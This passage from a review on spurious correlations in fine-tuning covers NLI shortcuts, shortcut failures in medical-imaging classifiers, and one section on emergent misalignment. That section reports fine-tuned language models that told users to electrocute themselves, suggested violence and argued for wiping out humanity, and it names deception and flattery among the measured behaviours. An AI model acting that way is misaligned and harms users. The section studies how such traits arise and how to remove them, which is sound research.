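| FLYP | 21.5% | 87.2% |
| StarFT | 40.2% | 90.1% |

None of these models was trained on Waterbirds, so their scores are not comparable with the roughly 90% from group methods. The scores also don't show whether StarFT could withstand a correlation as strong as the one in the Waterbirds training data.

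Part of StarFT's benefit may come from staying close to the source model. On four variants of ImageNet, FLYP averaged 60.6% accuracy. Adding the second term raised the average to 63.2% with unaltered captions, 63.8% with random words in the captions, and 64.2% with spurious descriptions. The descriptions therefore account for a small part of the gain on these variants. Kim and colleagues' results do not establish how much the descriptions contribute on Waterbirds, where the improvement was largest.

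## Unintended traits from narrow fine-tuning of language models

Fine-tuning data for a language model can contain a spurious feature in its answers as well as its inputs. If all the answers seem careless or hostile towards the user, the model may learn that trait and show it when answering questions that have little to do with the target task.

### Word overlap and the HANS test

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge", although both contain all of its words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models ignored such differences and relied on word overlap. In the MultiNLI training set, 2,158 examples supported the rule that the second sentence follows if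 all its words appear in the first, and only 261 contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, so a model could learn an exception for negation and otherwise keep the rule.

The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs, and the rule gives the wrong answer for half of them. After fine-tuning, BERT, an early pretrained language model, scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS, it was right at least 95% of the time when the rule gave the correct answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, BERT's accuracy was between 4% and 16%, depending on the type of sentence, compared with 50% for guessing.

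BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, even though earlier work had found that it could handle grammar that depends on telling them apart. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuning data had not made clear how this knowledge applied to the task. Adding 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of the training set, raised BERT's accuracy on HANS to 100%. The improvement did not always extend to sentence types missing from the added examples. When the only passive examples added were ones where the second sentence did not follow from the first, BERT misclassified every passive example where it did follow, probably because it had learned a new spurious rule.

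Better pretraining helped only under some conditions. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that pretrained models did as poorly as models trained from scratch when counterexamples were scarce in the fine-tuning data. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a comparison in which RoBERTa and the far larger GPT-3 scored similarly on HANS after fine-tuning on MultiNLI. Both models are old, but the comparison suggests that size alone did not solve the problem.

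### From insecure code to harmful answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money and argued for wiping out humanity.

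To measure the effect, researchers usually have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, whether it is harmless and well-meaning) and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original misalignment rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues ran a control experiment that presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

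In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and three other models, using secure code as the control. The table gives average alignment scores on the eight selected questions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
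| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Other teams have produced the effect with bad medical, financial and sports advice, and with examples of models exploiting loopholes in harmless tasks. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 13 such datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers, and these showed almost no broad misalignment. They trained each model once per dataset, so they did not measure how much the results vary between runs.

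Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. They found that models with similar overall rates of these behaviours could differ greatly in which ones had become worse.

### A trait that predicts the training answers

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan et al., 2026) explains emergent misalignment as reliance on a correlated latent factor, a hidden property that all the training examples share. The insecure-code examples teach the model to write flawed code, but they also look like the work of someone who wishes the user harm. Either "write flawed code when asked for code" or "act against the user" would predict the training answers. The data contains no helpful answers to ordinary questions, which would count against the broader trait.

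Their account describes a model as a mixture of personas, or characters that it can take on:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ over personas p of P(answer | prompt, p) · P(p | prompt)

Suppose a malicious persona has a probability of 0.1% and would write a given piece of flawed code 90% of the time, compared with 1% for a helpful persona. By Bayes' rule, one such training example multiplies the odds of the malicious persona by 90, which raises its probability to about 8%. A second raises it to about 89%. If the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, both personas are equally likely to write it, so the odds don't change. Gradient descent does not apply Bayes' rule exactly, but this calculation shows why the stated purpose of the code could matter. If the model raises the malicious persona's probability for all prompts, its answers on other subjects change too.

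This explains why the training data is consistent with the broader trait, but not why a model would learn that trait instead of the narrow rule. The trait may be easier to learn, like the spurious features that networks tend to learn from image data. Costa and Vicente cite work by Soligo and colleagues that suggests this.

### Removing the trait during fine-tuning

The method that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose, GRASP, does not require anyone to name the unwanted trait. It uses LoRA, with a correction ΔW for each weight matrix, and has three stages:

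1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. For each weight matrix, find the strongest direction in ΔW. A singular value decomposition gives this as a pair of unit vectors, u for the layer's output and v for its input. Save the vectors and discard the fine-tuned model.
3. Fine-tune the source model again. At each step, remove the part of the gradient g that lies along the saved direction:

g_new = g − (uᵀ g v) · u vᵀ

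If u and v are both (1, 0) and the gradient has rows (3, 1) and (2, 4), for example, the new rows are (0, 1) and (2, 4). The source model keeps whatever it already had along this direction, and fine-tuning can't add to it there. (With the Adam optimiser this holds only approximately, but in a test on the medical model the leftover change was small.)

The method works only if the strongest direction represents the trait and not the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove this under three assumptions: the trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, the task spreads its push over many directions, and the trait's push is much stronger. Let a be the average strength of the trait's push, m the strength of the task's average push, and r the number of directions over which the task spreads it. If u* and v* are the true directions of the trait, then:

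|u · u\*| · |v · v\*| ≥ 1 − 2m / (a√r) − (a term that shrinks as the dataset grows)

The first two terms give 0.92 when a = 5m and r = 25, so the method finds nearly the right direction, but they give zero when a = m and r = 4, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that a malicious persona meets the strength condition because it is unlikely under the source model, but this is an assumption about the training data that a developer would have to check.

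Researchers tested GRASP on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The target task was to write vulnerable code, so a high task score means the model still produces security flaws. An epoch is one pass through the fine-tuning data.

| Method | Misaligned share of coherent answers | Vulnerable code on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Removing labelled directions from activations, best of two versions | 0.5% | 84.8% |
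| Removing a labelled direction from gradients, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Removing a labelled direction from gradients, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The claim that GRASP keeps 98% of task performance is based on the model writing vulnerable code 92.3% of the time after GRASP and 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. This compares three epochs of GRASP with about two of ordinary fine-tuning. With two epochs, GRASP keeps 92%. The source model already wrote vulnerable code 39.9% of the time, so three epochs of GRASP preserved about 97% of the increase from fine-tuning, which is still a strong result.

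The evidence that the misalignment is gone is narrower. It comes from 100 answers to each of eight questions, which could miss behaviours that the questions don't elicit. The paper also reports that misalignment fell from 59.1% to zero when incoherent answers were included. That 59.1% is about 473 low-scoring answers, of which at most 32 were coherent (4.0% of at most 800 coherent answers), so more than nine in ten were incoherent. GRASP therefore seems to have prevented a general breakdown as well as a hostile persona. The comparison also lacks a run that removes a random direction from each matrix, which would show how much of the benefit comes simply from restricting the update.

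Two smaller tests used a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the first, which trained the model on bad medical advice, GRASP lowered the share of misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5% without weakening the narrow behaviour. The second used ordinary Reddit posts about finance, of which 70% leaned politically right and the rest were neutral. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.34 to 0.47, while fine-tuning with GRASP raised it to 0.40. This matters for developers because nobody wrote the posts to instil a political view. The model's financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5 for quality with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning, both below the source model's 1.69.

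### Personas that exist before fine-tuning

A rival explanation is that the source model already contains a harmful persona, which fine-tuning only amplifies. To look for one, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same text after a prompt describing its speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the text was identical, differences in the model's activations reflected its information about the speaker. The main directions of this difference were similar across four unrelated domains, with an overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

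These directions can cause misalignment. When Nadaf added them to the original model's activations, the share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 45.4%, and the answers remained coherent. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the share from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%.

Other evidence also suggests that the source model influences these traits. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores on the same questions afterward. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that the same three attention heads ranked among the five most important in every misaligned model. This overlap is consistent with a shared starting structure, although similar training could also have produced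 it.

A pre-existing persona is compatible with the latent-factor account, which requires some trait for fine-tuning to pick up. The disagreement is over how separate the trait is from the task. In Nadaf's experiment, removing the persona directions also reduced the score for the narrow behaviour from 0.90 to zero, whereas GRASP preserved the behaviour. A reckless medical adviser may be one form of the reckless persona. If so, no method could remove the persona and keep the adviser. However, Nadaf's score for the narrow behaviour came from the same alignment judgement as the main result, so it was bound to fall when all answers became more aligned.

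Results also conflict on where to intervene. Nadaf also removed the persona directions from the gradient, much as GRASP does, and the misaligned share hardly changed (26.6% against 26.7%). However, Nadaf took the directions from activations before fine-tuning and restricted only two kinds of weight matrix, while GRASP takes them from a finished update and covers all seven kinds. Nadaf found that the activation directions barely overlapped with the directions of the weight changes that produced misalignment. But when Nadaf blocked directions taken from the weight updates of misaligned models, the share fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, so the choice of directions may not fully explain why the two methods' results differ.

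Nadaf's results also weaken the best evidence for the latent-factor account. At the first training step, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code with an educational purpose. By the end of training, however, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version, the reverse of the original finding. Each model gave only 400 answers, so the counts are small and the test may have been too weak to detect the effect of purpose.

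### Fragility under any fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning may damage language models in general, with harmful answers as one symptom. Costa and Vicente's coherence scores can be used to test this. The scores include DeepSeek-V3.1, which they left out of their main analysis.

| Model | Coherence before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
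| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3 | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.0 | 28.1 | 7.4 |

After fine-tuning on either secure or insecure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered most of the ordinary questions with code. Its alignment score fell from 87.7 to 79.2 after secure code and to 55.0 after insecure code, but only 18 of the 240 answers in the insecure-code test could be scored. On a questionnaire that the model answered as various characters, the consistency of its repeated answers fell by about 35% with either kind of code. Costa and Vicente attribute these changes to a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. Without the secure-code control, the drop in alignment would have looked like another case of emergent misalignment.

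Fragility explains the other models' results less well. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o lost more than 25 points of alignment but less than four points of coherence. Qwen3 was less coherent after secure code than after insecure code, yet its alignment score was 21 points higher after secure code. Nadaf found a similar contrast when fine-tuning on four domains at once, with 26.9% of answers misaligned after bad advice and 1.0% after an equal amount of harmless data.

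The training settings may explain some of the fragility. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned the Qwen and DeepSeek models on code with a learning rate of 0.0002, twenty times the rate Domingues and colleagues used. High learning rates also caused much of the damage to image models in the earlier robustness experiments.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo misalignment almost at once, but that most of this effect came from differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper argues that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied and may partly reflect superficial properties of the data.

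Costa and Vicente propose a more specific kind of damage, persona-model collapse, in which the model becomes worse at keeping characters distinct. They had models answer 30 questions about moral values as each of 100 characters, ten times per question, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o answered 0 or 5 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after insecure code. Across the four main models, the consistency of repeated answers fell by 60% after secure code and 75% after insecure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general. Training on insecure code did not detectably lower any of the four models' scores on a test of general knowledge.

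The questionnaire also offers some evidence that the models trained on insecure code had not simply adopted a villainous persona. The original models rated care and fairness low when playing hostile characters, while the models trained on insecure code mostly rated them high. But those models also tended to rate other values high, so they may just have favoured high ratings regardless of the value.

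### Observations that would separate the accounts

The accounts predict different results in several experiments, and more than one of them could be partly right.

| Experiment | Correlated trait | Persona already in the source model | General fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same flawed code, with a harmless purpose stated | Much less misalignment | Much less misalignment | Little difference |
| Helpful answers on other topics added to the insecure code | Misalignment falls and the flawed code remains | Misalignment falls, perhaps with the flawed code | Helps only as far as it preserves coherence |
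| Source model pretrained without text from hostile characters | Fine-tuning can still build the trait | Little misalignment | No difference |

A fair test of the effect of stated purpose needs models that become misaligned often enough to measure, and coherence scores for each model. Adding helpful answers to the fine-tuning data would be like adding counterexamples to MultiNLI, since they break the link between the task and the trait. Given the findings of *An Emergent Mirage*, the added answers should be as long as the originals.

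Separating a new association from an existing persona is harder. The most direct way would be to change the pretraining data, but that is practical only for small models. An easier experiment would apply GRASP and Nadaf's activation method to the same model, with random directions as a control for each, and use an automatic security checker to measure the narrow behaviour, writing flawed code. If removing the persona with Nadaf's method still eliminated the flawed code by this measure, while GRASP preserved it, GRASP would be removing an association that fine-tuning had added. If both methods removed the flawed code along with the misalignment, the narrow behaviour would probably depend on the persona itself.

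## Documented failures in medical imaging

Most of the experiments so far used correlations that researchers had planted or selected. Medical datasets often contain strong correlations by accident, because hospitals differ both in their equipment and in how ill their patients are. If a model can identify which hospital an image came from, it can use the hospital as evidence for the diagnosis without detecting any sign of disease.

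### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and an Indiana hospital network. They fine-tuned models pretrained on ImageNet to detect pneumonia and measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it.

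| Fine-tuning data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

When Zech and colleagues pooled the test X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, the model trained on both reached 0.931, far above its result at either one. The difference comes from the pairs of X-rays that the pooled AUC compares. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH. About 91% of the pneumonia cases therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. Random pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without then divide roughly as follows:

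| X-ray with pneumonia | X-ray without pneumonia | Share of pairs | AUC of the model trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73% | at least 0.98 |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18% | 0.805 |
| NIH | NIH | 7% | 0.733 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 2% | not reported |

The pooled AUC is the average of the last column, weighted by the shares. It can reach 0.931 only if the model ranks at least 98% of the pairs in the first row correctly, which a model can do by giving Mount Sinai X-rays higher scores than NIH ones. Ranking by hospital alone orders every pair in the first row correctly, every pair in the last row incorrectly, and half of the rest correctly by chance. The resulting AUC is 0.73 + 0.5 · (0.18 + 0.07), or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this ranking on their test set.

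A model could easily learn to rely on which hospital system an X-ray came from, because the image itself revealed the source. A network trained to recognise the hospital system was right on more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospital systems, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both systems had the same rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. When the rates differed about tenfold, the internal AUC rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

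Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its results are imprecise. For the model trained on both systems, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC there runs from 0.745 to 0.885. That model still had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, so there is no sign that combining the training data made it worse. However, the pooled test greatly overstated how well it detected pneumonia.

### COVID-19 detectors at new hospitals

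Many early COVID-19 detectors had a more extreme version of this problem. Their developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with 408 COVID-positive X-rays that a GitHub repository had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and negative X-rays from NIH. The models did well on new images from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. Models trained on the Valencia data also performed worse on the GitHub and NIH images, even though the Valencia positives and negatives came from the same region.

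DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Some patients with a positive laboratory test have no visible signs of COVID-19 on an X-ray, so they repeated the evaluation, counting only patients in whom a radiologist had noted such signs. The drop remained. It also occurred with a linear probe on an ImageNet encoder, where feature distortion can't be the cause, and with a small network trained from scratch, which had no source model to inherit a bias from. The most likely cause is therefore the correlation in the training data.

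Maps of the image regions that most affected the model's COVID-19 prediction often highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the image collections. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, because the collections differed in how patients were positioned.

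Testing a classifier at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. Suppose that at both the original hospital and the new one, 80% of COVID-19 patients and 20% of other patients are X-rayed from front to back, as is common for patients who cannot stand. A classifier that recognises only the direction of the X-ray is then right for 80% of patients at either hospital, so the external test shows no drop in accuracy even though the classifier has learned nothing about lungs.

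DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the direction of the X-ray and the patient's sex in data from new hospitals, and that both their datasets contained the difference in positioning. Some of the accuracy that remained in the external test could therefore also come from shortcuts. The researchers conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the models' performance.

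### Text annotations in a medical encoder

The labelled data was the main problem in these cases, but a source model can add one of its own. If a general-purpose encoder represents two images as similar because of an irrelevant detail, every model built on it may inherit the flaw. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such flaws in encoders trained without task labels. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.)

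A COVID-19 classifier trained on features from PubMedCLIP, a CLIP-type encoder for medical images, had an accuracy of 88.6% averaged over the two classes. The data combined 2,597 older X-rays from NIH with 535 from a GitHub collection that included both infected and uninfected patients. Accuracy differed sharply between the two sources, which the average did not show. The classifier was right on every NIH image, all of which were negative, but on only 75.2% of the GitHub images, where it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of uninfected patients.

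Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to find the cause of the false alarms. BiLRP divides the similarity of two images into contributions from pairs of features, one from each image. In their examples, two COVID-19 X-rays had similar representations because both contained text annotations. X-rays of uninfected patients in the GitHub collection could contain such annotations too, which would explain the false alarms.

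This analysis shows that the encoder gives weight to text, but not how many of the false alarms result from it. Every positive image in the classifier's training data came from the GitHub collection, so the data also linked that collection to COVID-19. A different encoder might therefore have produced some of the same errors.

Kauffmann and colleagues found related flaws in encoders for ordinary photographs, where the effect on accuracy is easier to test. CLIP represented two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. Adding the logo to every test image lowered a truck classifier's accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two encoders trained without captions, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people in pictures of fish. On a balanced set of pictures that all contained people, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' fell from 83.1% to 75.6%. A network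 trained on labels was generally more stable.

The training methods may explain these differences. Text in an image often helps CLIP match the image with its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise different crops of the same picture, and a person in the centre is likely to appear in most of the crops. More training images would not necessarily remove either incentive.

### Retinal encoders on photographs from another country

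An encoder's training on the right kind of image does not guarantee that its features will transfer. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and doctors screen for it with photographs of the back of the eye. Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026), in *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, compared three frozen encoders on this task:

- RETFound, trained on about 1.6 million retinal images without labels.
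- MedSigLIP, trained on over 33 million medical images of many kinds with accompanying text.
- EfficientNet-B0, a small network trained on ImageNet.

The same kind of small head was trained on each encoder to detect disease severe enough for referral to a specialist, using 3,662 photographs from a hospital in India. The models were then tested on 1,744 photographs from France without further adjustment.

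| Encoder | AUC on new photographs from India | AUC on photographs from France | Reported drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 0.985 | 0.915 | 0.070 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.981 | 0.745 | 0.236 |
| RETFound | 0.984 | 0.697 | 0.286 |

In India, the encoders performed about the same. In France, the retinal encoder, RETFound, did worst, and it was statistically significantly worse than the ImageNet encoder, EfficientNet-B0. When grading severity on a five-level scale, neither of these two correctly identified any of the 270 French photographs with mild disease. MedSigLIP identified about 15% of them.

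Poyrazer and colleagues attribute RETFound's result to its training objective. RETFound was trained to fill in missing parts of images, which may favour local visual detail and make it harder for a small head to separate the disease from other properties of the image. MedSigLIP was trained to match whole images with text, which may favour features that correspond to medical concepts and vary less with the camera.

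The benchmark did not test this hypothesis. The encoders also differ in size, training data and image resolution. MedSigLIP received images with four times as many pixels, which is a clear advantage for finding tiny lesions. Its training data is also partly proprietary, so the test photographs could have been in it. The AUC in India was 0.984, but it should have been low if a small head couldn't extract the disease from RETFound's features. More likely, the head relied on features that predicted the disease in India but not in France.

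Full fine-tuning may reduce the problem. Poyrazer and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.822 for a fully fine-tuned RETFound on the same two datasets, compared with 0.697 for the frozen encoder. The advantage of linear probing under a large shift depends on good pretrained features, and RETFound's may not have been good enough. But the two figures come from different studies, so other differences in training could also have contributed to the gap.

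### The robustness index

Pathology has the most detailed measurements of how encoders represent the hospital an image came from. A laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it and scans it, and each step affects the image. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows images of the same kind of tissue from two Dutch medical centres, and those from one centre are markedly more purple. Developers train general-purpose encoders, often called pathology foundation models, on very large collections of such images, usually without labels. They then typically freeze the encoder and train a small model on its features.

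De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the robustness index to compare the influence of biology and medical centre on these features. For each image i, they find the k images with the most similar features. With y for the biological class and c for the medical centre, the index is:

R_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[yⱼ = yᵢ] / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[cⱼ = cᵢ]

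The inner sums run over the k neighbours of image i, and 1[…] equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The numerator counts neighbours of the same biological class, and the denominator counts neighbours from the same centre. De Jong and colleagues used k = 50. If an average image shares its cancer type with 30 of its 50 neighbours and its centre with 40, the index is 30/40, or 0.75. An index above 1 means the features group images more by biology than by centre.

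An encoder can have an index above 1 without ignoring the centre, since most neighbours could still come from the same centre. Neighbours that match on both properties, such as other patches of the same slide, add equally to both sums and pull the index towards 1.

De Jong and colleagues tested ten encoders on 2,000 small image patches, with five cancer types and five medical centres. Only one encoder, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. They also trained logistic regression on the features to predict either the cancer type or the centre. The results for four of the encoders were:

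| Encoder | Robustness index | Accuracy for cancer type | Accuracy for medical centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |

The two encoders with the lowest index in the table predicted cancer type most accurately. Information about the centre may have helped, because some centres supplied only three of the five cancer types. De Jong and colleagues therefore question whether the accuracy would hold at new centres.

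They also examined how the centre contributes to errors. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the most common class among its neighbours, so neighbours with the wrong class cause its mistakes. They tested this on two cancer types for which all five centres had supplied images. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of the neighbours responsible for a mistake would come from the same centre as the misclassified image. In Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest of these neighbours came from the same centre.

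### PathoROB and twenty encoders

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 20 encoders with a benchmark called PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. The benchmark includes a robustness index and measures of how strongly images cluster by centre and how much accuracy models built on the encoders' features lose at other centres.

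All 20 encoders had robustness deficits. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the team work, the medical centre could be identified from the encoders' features with 88–98% accuracy. Encoders with a low robustness index generalised worse to new centres. In one case, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

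Robustness varied widely between encoders. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the index in the preprint ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, with a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data. Encoders trained on both images and text also did comparatively well. The preprint's values are on a different scale from the original index. For example, Virchow2 scored 1.2 in the study by de Jong and colleagues but has a PathoROB score of about 0.86.

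Kömen and colleagues tried two kinds of correction that leave the encoder unchanged. Stain normalisation adjusts an image's colours before encoding, and batch correction removes differences between centres from the features after encoding. Both reduced the risk of errors but did not eliminate it.

PathoROB is becoming a standard test of robustness, but researchers at the company Aignostics helped develop it. Aignostics also develops the Atlas 2 encoders, which *Atlas 2* (Alber et al., 2026) reports are the most robust. An independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

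### From encoding a hospital to relying on it

An encoder can contain information about the hospital without causing errors. That information helps the head fit the fine-tuning data only if the hospital predicts the diagnosis there. In the pneumonia experiment, the X-rays always came from the same two hospital systems, but the model's advantage on the internal test appeared only when the systems' pneumonia rates differed.

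A test that recovers the hospital from a model's features measures whether the features encode the hospital. To measure whether the model's predictions rely on that information, researchers have to change the link between hospital and diagnosis and see whether the predictions get worse. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* with six frozen pathology encoders and four whole-slide image datasets, two of breast cancer, one of skin cancer and one of lung cancer. Each dataset had two classes and two medical centres.

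They varied the strength of the correlation in the training data and kept the number of training slides fixed. The measure of strength was Cramér's V. For two classes and two centres, it is:

V = √(χ² / M), where χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

M is the number of training slides. The sum runs over the four combinations of class and centre, O is the number of slides with that combination, and E is the number expected if class and centre were independent. When the two classes are equally large and so are the two centres, V has a simple meaning:

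| Cramér's V | Malignant slides from centre A | Benign slides from centre A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

V was always 0 in the test set, so relying on the centre did not help a model there. The team trained on ten random samples at each level of V and repeated this for five different splits of the data.

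To summarise the results, Carretero and colleagues plotted balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged equally over the classes) against V and computed the area under the curve, which they call AUCC. With five equally spaced levels, it is:

AUCC = 0.25 · (½A₀ + A₀.₂₅ + A₀.₅ + A₀.₇₅ + ½A₁)

Here A₀.₅ is the accuracy after training with V = 0.5, and so on. For accuracies of 90%, 88%, 84%, 76% and 50%, the AUCC is 79.5. A model with 79.5% accuracy at every level would get the same score, even though the correlation had no effect on it. The AUCC combines accuracy and robustness, so a low score can mean that the task was hard even without a correlation.

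A whole slide is too large to encode at once, so developers divide it into patches and train an aggregator to combine the patch features into one prediction. The table gives the AUCC with ABMIL, one of the two aggregators tested.

| Encoder | Skin (AI4SKIN) | Breast (CAMELYON16) | Breast (TCGA-BRCA) | Lung (TCGA-NSCLC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 |
| KEEP | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
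| Virchow2 | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 |
| UNI2 | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| Kaiko | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 |

Accuracy fell as the correlation grew, in most cases substantially, so the information about the centre in the encoders did affect predictions. But CONCH and KEEP stayed robust on TCGA-BRCA even when the correlation was strong. These two encoders, the only ones in the test trained on both images and text, also had the highest robustness index. Their slides clustered least by centre on a second measure, taken from the earlier paper *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025).

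Learning from text seems to have helped MedSigLIP, CONCH and KEEP, perhaps because medical descriptions mention the disease more often than the scanner. But PubMedCLIP also learned from text and still picked up annotations. KEEP scored barely better than chance on CAMELYON16, so an encoder that does well on one dataset may do badly on another.

Reliance also depended on how the slide model used the features. ABMIL had a higher average AUCC than the other aggregator, TransMIL, for five of the six encoders (all except KEEP). Both aggregators used the same encoder in each comparison, so a score for the encoder alone could not have predicted the difference.

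Carretero and colleagues used an artificial setting, with two centres per dataset and correlations as strong as V = 1. Some of the datasets were also small, such as TCGA-BRCA, which had only 39 slides of the rarer cancer type. The experiment therefore shows that encoded hospital information can cause errors, but not how common such errors are in clinical use.

### Why ComBat often made results worse

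If each hospital shifts an encoder's features by a fixed amount, subtracting the shift should solve the problem. ComBat, a method first developed for genetic data, estimates how each hospital changes the average and spread of every feature, then removes these changes while trying to preserve biological differences.

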